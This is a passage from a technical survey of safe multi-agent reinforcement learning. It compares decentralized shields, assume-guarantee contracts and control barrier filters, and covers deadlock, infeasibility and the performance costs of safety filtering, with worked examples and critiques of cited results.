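The simplest local masks give independent permissions, so an agent may take an action only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. In the example, both masks shrink to {0}, leaving only the joint action (0, 0). The agents lose two of their three safe joint actions, including the best one, which training cannot recover.

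Independent permissions can leave an agent with no allowed action. Melcer and colleagues mention a rule that an even number of agents must pick a certain action. If there are two agents and that action is 1, only the joint actions (0, 0) and (1, 1) are safe. Neither 0 nor 1 is safe against both of the other agent's choices, so both agents' masks are empty.

The agents can stay safe without communicating if they agree on restrictions beforehand. In the original example, if the second agent always chooses 0, the first can choose freely, so the masks {0, 1} and {0} permit (0, 0) and (1, 0). Restricting the first agent to 0 instead permits (0, 0) and (0, 1). No pair of masks can permit all three safe joint actions, because the first agent would need 1 in its mask for (1, 0) and the second would need it for (0, 1), which would also permit the unsafe (1, 1). Any decentralized shield for this example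 has to give up a safe joint action, so it matters how a method decides which one.

### Growing the masks one action at a time

In 2022, Melcer and colleagues published a method that splits a finished centralized shield into local ones. For each state of the shield, it builds the masks as follows:

1. Pick any joint action that the centralized shield permits, and put each agent's part of it in that agent's mask.
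2. Take another action of one agent and list every new joint action that it would make possible.
3. Add the action to the mask if the centralized shield permits all of them. Otherwise, reject it.
4. Repeat this for the remaining actions of every agent.

The first step always succeeds because a centralized shield leaves at least one safe joint action in every state it can reach. No mask is ever empty, so the method can also handle the rule about even numbers.

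The corridor example shows how much the starting point matters. With the blue robot in cell 3 and the orange one in cell 4, the centralized shield permits six of the nine joint actions, but independent permissions leave only one, in which the robots move apart. The table gives the result of the steps above for three starting points.

| Starting joint action (blue, orange) | Blue's mask | Orange's mask | Joint actions left |
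|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | left, stay | stay, right | 4 |
| (left, left) | left | left, stay, right | 3 |
| (right, right) | left, stay, right | right | 3 |

In the second row, orange has what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. It may do anything, and blue has to move left in case orange follows. In the third row, blue has the right of way.

The same thing happens in the example with 0 and 1. If the method starts from (0, 0) and considers the first agent's actions first, it keeps (1, 0), the best outcome. If it considers the second agent's actions first, it keeps (0, 1) and loses (1, 0). The starting action and the order are arbitrary, and the method does not use rewards, so it keeps the best outcome only by luck.

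Each agent must also be able to tell which state the shield is in. Suppose each agent controls a water valve and can observe only the flow through the others' valves. If an open valve sometimes lets no water through, the other agents cannot always distinguish it from a closed one, so they cannot track the state of a shield that remembers valve positions. The method therefore also rejects any action that would leave an agent unsure of the shield's state.

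Melcer and colleagues tested two agents on the same four grid maps as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. On average, the centralized shield permitted 23.30 of the 25 joint actions in a state, and the local masks together permitted 22.07. In a second environment, where agents have momentum, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. The losses are small when averaged over all states of the shield, but the local masks are more restrictive where the agents are close together. In the corridor, even the best split removes a third of the safe joint actions.

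Neither the centralized nor the decentralized shields allowed a collision on the grid maps. Most of the results support Melcer and colleagues' conclusion that neither kind consistently earned more reward. But when agents started at random positions, the decentralized shields earned less than the centralized ones on two maps, with 80.3 compared to 88.4 on Pentagon and 73.1 compared to 78.1 on SUNY. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error, so the loss of coordination probably reduced reward in those cases.

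The method needs a complete centralized shield, and therefore a model and a safety rule. All agents must also observe the same safety-relevant information, such as their relative positions. Melcer and colleagues report that even for these simple environments, they wrote several models with subtle but serious bugs before they had an accurate one.

Computing the centralized shield took about five minutes, and splitting it among the agents took less than 30 seconds. Splitting removes the need for communication, but it doesn't make larger teams possible, because the centralized shield still grows exponentially with the number of agents. For just two agents on a grid, it had 71,130 states before duplicates and unreachable states were removed.

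### When agents observe different things

Robots with short-range sensors do not all observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) extends the method to such teams. An agent must use the same mask in all states that look the same to it, and that mask may contain only actions permitted in every one of those states.

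In one example, two agents each choose between actions a₀ and a₁. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, but only the first agent can tell the two states apart. If they agree that the first agent always chooses a₀, the second must choose a₀ in one state and a₁ in the other, which it cannot do without knowing the state. If they agree that the second agent always chooses a₀, the first can choose whichever action the state requires, and the team is safe.

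An arbitrary choice of masks can therefore fail where another would succeed, and the number of possible choices grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues pass the search to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. For each state, they first list every set of masks to which no further action can be added safely. In the example with 0 and 1, there are two such sets. The solver then has to meet three conditions:

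- It chooses one set of masks for each state.
- If the chosen set excludes an action in some state, the agent may not take that action after any observation it could make there.
- Every observation leaves the agent at least one action.

A solution is a protocol that all agents follow from then on. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether a decentralized shield exists. This method always finishes, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists. Giving agents a short memory can help. For example, an agent that observes only positions can work out velocities from two successive observations.

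In the hardest test, two agents could see only the squares next to them and had to move at every step. Each had a flashlight that revealed the other agent within five squares for one step and then needed time to recharge. The SAT solver produced a shield, but the 2022 method and an arbitrary choice of masks did not. The table shows the average discounted reward, with safety violations per 100 episodes in brackets for the unshielded agents.

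| Map | Recharge time | Local shield, no memory | Local shield, one step of memory | Centralized shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 6 × 6 | 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |
| 10 × 10 | 2 | −52.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 43.2 (6.9) |
| 10 × 10 | 3 | −109.6 | 38.1 | 14.5 | 18.3 (9.3) |

On the small map, agents that must stay safe without communication lose much of their freedom to move, especially when the flashlight recharges slowly. An agent that does not know where the other one is can hardly move without risking a collision. The single step of memory helps because it lets the agents move safely for a short time after the light goes out.

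On the large map, agents using the local shield with memory earned more reward than those using the centralized one, although the centralized results varied widely between runs. Melcer and colleagues had already seen decentralized shields do surprisingly well in another environment. They suggest that an agent can learn to predict a local mask because it depends only on what the agent observes. A centralized shield may block an action because of something the agent cannot observe, which makes the environment seem to change at random.

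Before training, the designer needs a model, a safety rule and a description of what each agent may observe in each state. The protocol protects only agents that follow it, so the designer would have to treat a human driver as part of the environment and allow for everything that driver might do.

### Shields that merge and split

The dynamic shields of Xiao and colleagues merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart, so only nearby agents need to communicate. A merged shield works like a small centralized one. In the example with 0 and 1, it would let the two agents use all three safe joint actions.

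These shields change with the agents' positions, and the program computes them only for a limited number of steps ahead. Brorholt and colleagues object that this does not guarantee lasting safety. Suppose a vehicle moves at four cells per step and can slow by one cell per step. If it brakes at once, it covers three cells, then two, then one. With an obstacle six cells ahead, a shield computed for only two steps ahead detects no collision, because the vehicle covers only five cells in two steps. The vehicle hits the obstacle in the third step, even though it has been braking from the start.

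The objection matters less for robots that can stop immediately, and Xiao and colleagues recorded no collisions on their grid maps. For vehicles with momentum, the designer has to know how many steps to look ahead, and looking further takes more computation. The method also needs a model while the agents are running and a working connection between neighbours.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues avoid both the connection and the centralized shield by letting each agent rely on guarantees from others. In their main example, ten cars drive in a line, and a separate learning agent controls each car except the first. An agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Once per second, it chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s, so cars can reverse. To be safe, every gap must stay above 0 and below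 200 metres. If a gap reaches 0, both cars are damaged and stop.

A shield that protects only the gap in front of its own car exists for the last car in the line, but not for a car in the middle. In the safety game, the car behind belongs to the environment, so the environment can make it hit the middle car and bring that car to a standstill. The damaged car can then do nothing if the car in front reverses into it or drives more than 200 metres away, so the environment can always force a violation. Observing the gap behind would not help, because a driver cannot stop someone else from running into the car.

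Human drivers deal with this by assuming that the car behind will brake. A program can make the same assumption when it computes a shield, provided that the car behind has a shield that makes the assumption true. Brorholt and colleagues number the cars from the back. Car 1 has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee that it won't hit car 2 without depending on any other car's guarantee. The program then removes from the model every move that would violate this guarantee and computes the shield for car 2. Car 3's shield depends on car 2's guarantee, and so on to the front car.

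This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and the order keeps it sound. If two agents each guaranteed safety only as long as the other was safe, both could cause an accident without either having violated its guarantee first. With a fixed order, the first guarantee holds unconditionally, so the second holds too, and so does every later one. Together, the guarantees imply the safety rule for the whole line.

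The computation is fast because each game contains only the two speeds and the distance that one agent observes. For three cars and a maximum gap of 50 metres, the local shield took 3 seconds to compute, while the centralized shield took 78 minutes. For the full 200 metres, where the researchers had given up computing a centralized shield, the local one took 6.5 seconds. All nine agents have the same kind of observations and the same rule, so they can use the same shield, and a longer line of cars needs no further computation.

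A second case study shows that the promises do not have to form a single line. Ten chemical production units pass liquid to one another and to two consumers. A unit can open or close its inflows but cannot stop its outflow. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run empty. Unit 9 cannot keep from running empty on its own, because its outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have every unit promise not to run empty, even those the original rule does not require to, and each unit relies on the units that feed it. The program computed these shields in less than a second.

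The promises also simplify learning. Once nothing can hit a car from behind, its agent has to learn only how to follow the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore train one agent at a time, starting with the car behind the leader and working backwards. They score a policy by adding up all the gaps over 100 seconds, so lower is better. Their method scored 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres, while shielded cars that acted at random scored 71,871. The best unshielded policy, trained with MAPPO, scored 16,854, or about 19 metres, but its cars followed so closely that they risked a crash. In the chemical plant, though, the shielded agents had the better score, 172 compared with 291 for MAPPO.

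The designer has to supply the promises and their order, as well as the model and the rule. Brorholt and colleagues call finding the promises an art and leave automating it to future work, although they found suitable ones fairly easily in both case studies. A suitable order may not exist. If the ten cars drove around a ring road, each would have another car behind it, so no car could make the first promise.

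### Promises that depend on one another

Adalat and colleagues allow such circular promises by checking them all at once. A contract in their method consists of one promise per agent, written in linear temporal logic. The program certifies a contract in four steps:

1. It checks that the promises together imply the global safety rule.
2. It turns each promise into an automaton and combines all the automata with the model of the environment.
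3. It removes every state in which an agent has broken its promise. It then removes every state in which no set of non-empty masks, one per agent, keeps all permitted joint actions inside the remaining states, and repeats this until nothing changes.
4. If the starting state is still there, it certifies the contract and gives each agent its mask.

This avoids the flaw in circular reasoning because the proof is by induction over time. At the start, no agent has broken a promise. If that is still true at some later step, it remains true after any combination of actions the masks permit. Each agent can therefore rely on the others, because the program has already checked all the masks together.

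If several sets of masks pass the check in the same state, the program chooses the one with the most individual actions and, if there is a tie, the one with the most joint actions. In the corridor, this selects the first row of the table, where both robots may stay. In the example with 0 and 1, the two possible sets tie on both counts, so the program uses a fixed but arbitrary ordering. Adding the promise "the second agent always chooses 0" makes it choose the set that allows (1, 0). A stricter promise can therefore lead to a better result, because it determines which safe joint actions remain allowed.

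This example does not require circular promises, because the second agent can keep its promise without help. The method of Brorholt and colleagues could therefore use that promise too. The example shows the advantage of promises over independent permissions, but showing the advantage of circular promises over ordered ones requires a case like the ring road.

Adalat and colleagues also automate part of the search for promises. The designer still has to write a vocabulary of statements about each agent, such as "this train gives way to that one". The program combines these into short formulas, tries up to about 12,000 contracts and keeps the certified ones in a library. Each agent must be able to work out its own mask from its observations and the name of the current contract.

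### Letting rewards choose the contract

All contracts in the library are safe, but some permit better teamwork than others. Adalat and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to choose among them. Such algorithms repeatedly pick one of several options with unknown payoffs and have to balance trying new options against using the best one so far. Here, the agents train under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records their average reward. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

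m + β·√(log(1 + N) / n),

where m is the contract's average reward, n is the number of blocks it has had, N is the total number of blocks and β controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose β is 1, one contract has averaged 5.0 over 16 blocks and another earned 4.6 in its only block. Their values are 5.43 and 6.30, so the algorithm gives the second contract another try.

The agents keep learning, so old results become misleading. After each block, the algorithm therefore multiplies all earlier counts and rewards by 0.95, which halves the weight of a result after about 14 blocks. The algorithm changes the contract only between episodes. The agents have to agree on the new contract then, but they don't need to communicate during an episode.

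Adalat and colleagues prove that if at least one contract in the library permits the best safe policy overall, then the best policy under that contract is just as good. They do not prove that the library will contain such a contract or that the bandit algorithm will settle on it.

### Six environments and a missing comparison

The experiments covered six small environments and 15 algorithmic variants. Eight had no shield, including three that treated safety as a constraint on cost. Five used ordinary shields and two used contracts. The table lists the rules and the results of the search for contracts. The last column shows whether a shield with independent permissions exists. Adalat and colleagues call this a factorised shield, but it is unrelated to the region-based factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues.

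| Environment | Agents | Safety rule | Contracts tried | Contracts certified | Independent permissions possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland (trains) | 2 | no train is deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 | no failed attempt to collect food | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
| Car Platoon | 2 | every gap stays between 0 and 20 | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connector (routing) | 2 | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
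| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | empty robots make way for requested deliveries | 1,369 | 16 | no |
| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner always has a way back before reaching the goal | 2 | 1 | no |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. The runner cannot guarantee that it can get back, because either door holder might step off a plate. Adalat and colleagues therefore gave it a cautious shield that keeps it out of the doorways and everything beyond them, so it can never reach the goal. The certified contract requires the door holders to stay on their plates until the runner arrives, which allows the runner to go through.

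The other two failures have similar causes. In Connector, an agent has no action that forces its teammate off its reserved route. In the warehouse, the robot in the way and the robot behind it sometimes have to make compatible moves in the same step, and neither has a move that is safe whatever the other does.

Adalat and colleagues trained each variant three times for a million steps. Where ordinary local shields were possible, contracts led to higher rewards, approaching those of a shielded learner that controls all agents centrally. The paper shows rewards only as learning curves, without final figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. In Pressure Plate, contracts were almost certain to outperform the ordinary shield, because that shield makes success impossible.

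The comparison also omits the strongest competing methods. The 2022 method of Melcer and colleagues starts from a single safe joint action, so it finds masks whenever a centralized shield exists and the agents share the necessary observations. Adalat and colleagues trained agents with a centralized shield in both Connector and the warehouse, but they did not try splitting it this way or test promises in a fixed order. In the warehouse, none of the contracts they kept was stricter than the global rule, so the benefit there seems to come from checking the masks together, which Melcer and colleagues also do, rather than from additional promises.

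Choosing among contracts added no noticeable training time. On Flatland, training took 1.04 hours with contracts and 1.06 with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library, which may take longer because the program has to certify each contract on a model that contains all agents. That model grows exponentially with the number of agents, and no environment had more than three. The local games of Brorholt and colleagues avoid this growth, but only where someone can find promises that work in a fixed order.

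### Masks learned without a model

In 2025, Melcer and colleagues tried to have agents learn their masks from experience, without a model or a written rule. The agents are told only when a violation has occurred. A neural network gives each of an agent's actions a score between 0 and 1, and the mask contains every action that scores above 0.5. The network divides all scores by the highest one, so the highest-scoring action always gets a 1 and the mask is never empty.

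After a violation, training lowers the score of at least one of the actions involved. If both agents choose 1 in the earlier example, one of them must lose that action, but the other may keep it. The agents can thus arrive at the masks {0, 1} and {0} without anyone writing a promise.

Melcer and colleagues tested two agents on a grid map and in two kitchens from the cooking game *Overcooked*, with ten runs each. In every environment, the number of unsafe actions per episode eventually fell to zero. On the grid map, agents initially collided on purpose because a collision ended the episode and spared them the small penalty for each further step. The learned masks soon prevented this. In the kitchens, unshielded agents kept colliding until late in training, and agents given a large collision penalty learned nothing useful. Agents with learned masks earned almost as much reward as the unshielded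 ones.

The agents had to cause violations before they could learn to avoid them, so the masks impose no hard constraint during training. The method also requires every agent to observe the whole state and to always have a safe action available, which a car already moving too fast to stop does not have.

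## What do shields and barrier functions cost in performance?

Decentralized shields rule out some safe joint actions because agents that choose separately cannot coordinate. Filters with full information can also reduce performance by being more cautious than the danger requires, bringing agents to a standstill, leaving them with no permitted action, or distorting what they learn. These problems have different causes, and fixing one can make another worse.

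### Caution

A filter with a hard guarantee has to guard against the worst case its assumptions permit, so it blocks many actions that would almost always be safe. Designers then include margins for errors in the model, the sensors and the brakes, and these margins add up.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, simulate two robots in corridors that cross at right angles. Each robot is a disc with a radius of 1 metre, and only one robot's centre may be inside a circular conflict region at any time. The region's radius is a robot's stopping distance plus a safety margin. The geometry requires a margin of just over 1.4 metres, but the simulations use 4. The robots can brake at 3.4 m/s², but the filter assumes only 30% of that. When both robots drive at the target speed of 3 m/s, the radius is therefore

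3² / (2 × 1.02) + 4 ≈ 8.4 metres.

With full braking and the smallest possible margin, it would be about 2.7 metres. Part of the difference makes up for situations where the brakes are too weak to satisfy the barrier condition, but the second robot still has to slow down much earlier.

Shields can be too cautious as well, as when a factored shield makes a robot wait at a border between regions.

### A head-on meeting

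Deadlock is a different problem, in which the agents stop even though a safe way past exists. Suppose two robots in an open space drive straight towards each other, each with its goal behind the other. They control their velocity directly, have a preferred speed of 1 m/s, and must stay at least 1 metre apart. With γ = 1 and the constraint divided equally, each robot may approach at no more than (D − 1)/2 m/s, where D is the distance between them in metres.

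Each robot's filter starts to intervene when the robots are 3 metres apart. At 1.2 metres, it limits forward speed to 0.1 m/s. Either robot could still step aside, because sideways motion doesn't bring them closer. But each filter selects the permitted action with the smallest squared deviation from the proposed one, which is to move forward at 1 m/s. Close to the safe distance, stopping has a squared deviation of 1, while stepping aside at 0.5 m/s without moving forward has one of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Both filters therefore stop their robots, and keep them stopped at every later step.

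Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, analyse this for robots that control their acceleration and use the braking-distance barrier. They define a robot as deadlocked if it stands still away from its goal and the filter outputs zero although the goal-seeking controller proposes to move. From the conditions for an optimal solution of the quadratic program, they show that the proposed action û must then satisfy

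û = ½ Σₖ μₖ(pₖ − p),

where p is the robot's position, pₖ is the position of a neighbour that blocks it, and μₖ is a positive number. Each μₖ can be read as the force with which that neighbour pushes back. In a deadlock, these forces exactly cancel the pull towards the goal.

The formula also suggests why crowds get stuck more easily than pairs. A robot with one blocking neighbour gets stuck only if its goal lies exactly behind that neighbour, but a robot with two can get stuck when its goal lies in any direction between them. If the two neighbours stand 60 degrees apart as seen from the robot, it can get stuck for any goal within that wedge.

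A full analysis becomes impractical as the number of robots grows. Each pair of robots may or may not block each other, so Grover and colleagues count up to 2^(N(N − 1)/2) patterns for N robots, which is 8 for three robots and about 35 trillion for ten. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) continues this analysis and identifies starting positions, goals and controller settings that always lead to deadlock.

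### Ways out of a deadlock

The simplest remedy for deadlock is a small random push. In the head-on case it should usually work, because once the robots are slightly out of line, moving toward their goals takes them further around each other. According to Rostomyan and colleagues, other researchers have shown that a two-robot deadlock of this kind is unstable. But Grover and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the robots won't fall back into deadlock after a push. They designed a decentralized controller that provably gets two or three robots out of deadlock, and tested it in simulation and on small Khepera robots.

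Preventing a deadlock is less disruptive than resolving one after the robots have stopped. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) proposes making the smallest speed change that prevents a deadlock. When two robots approach a narrow passage at almost the same speed, the slightly faster one speeds up just enough to clear it before the other arrives.

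In *Decentralized Safe and Scalable Multi-Agent Control under Limited Actuation*, Zinage, Jha and colleagues (2024) try to reduce the number of deadlocks by adding a term to each agent's action, similar to momentum in neural network training. Momentum carries part of the previous steps into the next one, and is commonly used when training gets stuck at a point where every small change makes the result worse. Zinage and colleagues do not claim to rule out deadlocks.

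Rostomyan and colleagues have the quadratic program minimize both the distance from the proposed accelerations and a term that favours one robot of each pair over the other. When the robots are stopped, the barrier condition does not depend on acceleration, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed and so has zero rate of change at zero speed. The objective alone then determines which robots move. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that if every goal-seeking controller proposes to move and one robot has priority over all the others, the robots cannot all stay stopped before at least one has cleared the crossing.

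The priority is only a preference, so the robots can cross in a different order. In one simulation, the robot with priority breaks down 10 metres before the centre of the crossing, and the other goes first. A stronger preference makes the yielding robot slow down earlier and arrive later. The method uses a central controller, and the simulations include only two robots, so it is unclear how much the method would delay robots in a busy warehouse.

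Most of this work pairs the filter with a fixed goal-seeking controller. A learning agent might do better, because it can discover that stepping aside earns more reward than standing still. But it must first try stepping aside, and in a crowd several agents may have to do so at once.

### When no permitted action remains

Suppose a robot drives along an aisle towards a stationary robot while a faster one approaches from behind. It has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or more to keep its distance from the robot in front, and accelerate at 0.3 m/s² or more to keep its distance from the one behind. It could easily do either but not both, and steering sideways does not help because both constraints concern motion along the aisle, so the quadratic program has no solution. The robot behind might be able to resolve the conflict by braking harder, but a fixed division of the braking does not require it to.

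Weak actuators can cause the same problem with a single constraint. The DGPPO paper by Zhang and colleagues notes that if agents could apply unlimited force, any smooth function would be a valid barrier for systems that are linear in the action. Limited force rules out many of these functions.

As long as its model holds, a shield always leaves the agents at least one safe action, because its winning region excludes states that have none. Excluding those states also confines the agents to a smaller part of the state space.

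A barrier filter needs a fallback for these cases. One option is the emergency braking of Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, but Rostomyan and colleagues object that it can cause deadlocks. They instead let the program violate the barrier condition by an amount δ, called slack, at a cost that grows with δ²:

dh/dt ≥ −γh − δ.

The program now always has a solution, but h can become negative. If the slack never exceeds δₘ, and the robots start with h no lower than −δₘ/γ, h stays above that level. The designer can therefore restore the guarantee by building the barrier with a larger margin d₀. If m is the margin the robots actually need, d₀ must satisfy

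d₀² ≥ m² + δₘ/γ.

For example, if m is 3 metres and δₘ/γ is 7 square metres, the designer must set d₀ to at least 4 metres. A larger penalty on slack cannot reduce δₘ to zero, because in some states even full braking by every robot does not satisfy the barrier condition. The larger margin deals with this infeasibility by making the filter more cautious.

### What the learner records

When a filter changes an action during training, the designer has to decide what the learning algorithm records. Suppose a robot proposes an acceleration of 1.0, the filter reduces it to 0.4, and the robot then earns a reward of 2. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record this step.

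| Record | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 1.0 | 2 |
| Penalized | 1.0 | 2 minus a penalty |
| As corrected | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both | 1.0 and 0.4, as separate entries | 2 minus a penalty for 1.0, and 2 for 0.4 |

If the action is recorded as proposed, the data correctly describe how the environment and the filter behave together, but the agent has no reason to prefer 0.4 to 1.0 without a penalty.

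Könighofer and colleagues recommend recording the corrected action, but the policy did not choose that action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any recorded action, while on-policy algorithms such as PPO expect actions from the current policy. The record also contains nothing about what happens after the policy proposes 1.0.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these options on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. The penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the filter replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones or projected them to the nearest safe one. With the penalty, the filtered agents also did better than the average of the same algorithms without a filter. Recording corrected actions, alone or together with penalized ones, seemed to help only with projection and reduced performance with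 replacement.

When actions were recorded as proposed, projection did much worse than replacement, probably because projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the permitted range, so the agent tries actions at the edge far more often than others. Random replacement spreads the agent's experience over all safe actions.

These results come from one agent on a simple task. With several agents, the correction of one robot's action can depend on what the others propose. A robot may therefore propose the same action twice in the same position and receive a penalty only once, which probably makes the penalty harder to learn from.

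### Behaviour without the filter

An agent that needs few corrections may still be unsafe without its filter. Gadipudi and colleagues found that agents trained with a filter collided in almost every episode once the filter was removed. Adding penalties during training did not solve the problem for teams.

Some researchers accept this dependence on the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots to choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections from their filters. It describes using the same filter in training and deployment as critical. This is reasonable if the filter can always stay on. If it fails, or needs information that is no longer available, the agents may be far more dangerous than they appeared in training.

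### The smallest correction and the best one

A minimal-interference filter compares actions only at the current step. In the head-on meeting, stopping is the smallest correction, but if the robots lose 1 for each step and gain 100 at their goals, stepping aside soon gives a higher total reward. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of filtering potentially myopic and say it can lead to deadlocks.

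*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* shows when this short-sightedness does not matter. Its main theorem concerns a perfect filter, defined by two properties:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps it in the largest possible safe set.
2. Any proposal that already does so passes through unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, a learning algorithm that normally converges also converges with the filter on. A policy that is optimal in the filtered environment gets as much reward as the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on after training.

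Neither property requires the replacement action to be close to the proposed one. Once an agent has learned to propose the best safe action, the filter leaves that action unchanged, so how it would have corrected a worse one no longer matters. Until then, the size of the corrections affects how quickly the agent learns and how well it performs. For a fixed controller or a frozen policy, the size of the corrections always matters, because neither can learn to propose better actions.

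The theorem applies to a team if one algorithm controls all the agents and a centralized shield permits every safe joint action. It does not apply to agents that learn separately, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Decentralized shields block some safe joint actions, so they do not meet the second condition.

### Counting permitted actions

Researchers often describe how restrictive a filter is by the share of actions it permits, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to lost reward. In Adalat and colleagues' example with two agents, only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. Suppose that (0, 0) earns 1, (0, 1) earns 2 and (1, 0) earns 10.

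| First agent's mask | Second agent's mask | Joint actions permitted | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The first two filters permit equally many joint actions, but one loses 8 of the 10 available points. The most restrictive filter loses nothing. The same effect occurs in larger environments, but it is hard to see in averages. A filter can remove half of all actions in an empty field without reducing reward, while blocking one action in a doorway may make the goal unreachable. On the grid maps of Melcer and colleagues, local masks permitted only about 5% fewer joint actions than the centralized shield, yet on one map the agents received 9% less reward.

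A better measure is the lost value,

max J(π) over all safe policies − max J(π) over the policies the filter permits,

where J is the expected reward. The best unsafe policy is the wrong comparison, because part of its reward comes from taking risks. The lost value is hard to calculate in practice, since it requires the best safe policy, and for large teams nobody can compute the centralized shield that would help to find it.

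A designer can give more weight in training to situations where too much caution would hurt performance most. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by training its filter on a larger share of situations from high-reward runs.

### When a filter speeds up learning

Filters can also improve performance. An agent that often collides spends much of its training on behaviour it will have to abandon, and a filter keeps it from exploring that behaviour.

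*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tested this with a simulated car on two tasks, with five runs per method. The stricter of its two filters simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car can then come to a safe stop. This filter allowed no violations in either task. In the first task, the car earns more for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. It learned substantially faster with the filter than without one, and ended with a higher reward. In the second task, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and the filter made little difference to learning speed or reward. The researchers suggest that the direct route to the goal was often safe anyway, so the filter had less harmful exploration to prevent.

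*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster learning and a higher average reward for a drifting car. The filter corrected the steering heavily at first and less as training went on.

Both studies involve a single vehicle, so they do not test deadlock or changing partners, but they show that safety methods need not reduce performance. On three of the four grid maps from 2021, two agents with a centralized shield also earned more reward than agents without one.

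### A claim of zero violations

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for teams in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, a three-page paper at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS. They say that their method consistently achieves zero violations, matches or surpasses existing methods, and provides safety without a loss of optimality.

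The method trains a policy with MAPPO, without explicit safety constraints, and then freezes it. A graph neural network learns a correction, which the method multiplies by a fixed number λ and adds to the policy's action. The network learns by imitating the solutions of a quadratic program, with additional losses for the barrier conditions. After training, the agents use the network instead of solving the program.

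In the test, agents must spread out over an equal number of landmarks without coming too close to each other or the edge of the area. The paper compares the method with plain MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO, an algorithm that restricts each policy update to keep costs within a set limit.

| Method | Return | Violation rate | Arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | −900 ± 44 | 31.2% | 84.8% |
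| Deng and colleagues | −938 ± 45 | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | −960 ± 55 | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | −1,019 ± 46 | 2.3% | 72.7% |

These figures contradict the claim of zero violations. The method had slightly more violations in the test than MACPO, although the difference is within the reported spread. Violations are unsurprising because a network that imitates a quadratic program doesn't have the program's guarantee. The method also doesn't protect agents while MAPPO learns the original policy, even though the paper says it prevents irreversible risks during exploration.

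The meaning of the violation rate is also unclear. The paper defines it as one minus the arrival rate, but that would give 17.1% for the new method and 15.2% for MAPPO, and neither figure matches the table. The paper does not report the number of agents either.

The claim about performance is better supported. Compared with plain MAPPO, the method reduced violations by about 89% and the average return by about 4%, and it achieved a higher average return than the two constrained methods. This is a good compromise if the violation rates are comparable. But the results don't show that the method is optimal, because the best safe return for this task is unknown and the spreads for the top three methods overlap. The frozen policy also cannot learn to work with the corrections it receives, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor policy may lead to excessive caution or to deadlocks in narrow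 passages.

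## Why is a new or context-specific rule hard to add?

Every filter described so far enforces a rule that a designer fixed before training. People who share a workplace with robots may want to add rules later, sometimes for a single room or a single afternoon. Wang and colleagues argue that barrier functions and factored shields are poorly suited to this because they have a fixed format, depend on strong prior knowledge, do not generalize to new scenarios, and have to change whenever the constraints change. Their example of a rule that a designer might not have anticipated is "Avoid blue obstacles, which indicate danger."

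Barrier functions can work in new scenarios. The barrier filter of Cai and colleagues needs only relative positions, velocities and braking limits, so it applies to any arrangement of obstacles. Learned barriers trained with 8 agents have controlled groups of 1,024. A shield is more closely tied to its setting because a program computes it for a particular map. Both kinds of filter have to change when the constraints change, but so do other safety methods. For example, a designer who penalizes violations has to change the penalty when the rule changes.

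How much work a change takes matters more. That depends on whether the designer can write the new rule in the filter's language, whether the model includes the things the rule mentions, and how much of the old filter remains valid.

### Rules that are hard to write formally

Temporal logic can express most safety rules. Adalat and colleagues write theirs with "and", "or", "next" and "weak until", where "φ weak until ψ" means that φ has to hold until ψ happens, or forever if ψ never does. "Stay out of the loading bay until the light is green" fits this pattern directly. Rules can also depend on context. If a robot must be out of an aisle one step after a person enters it, the rule is

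□(person → ○¬aisle).

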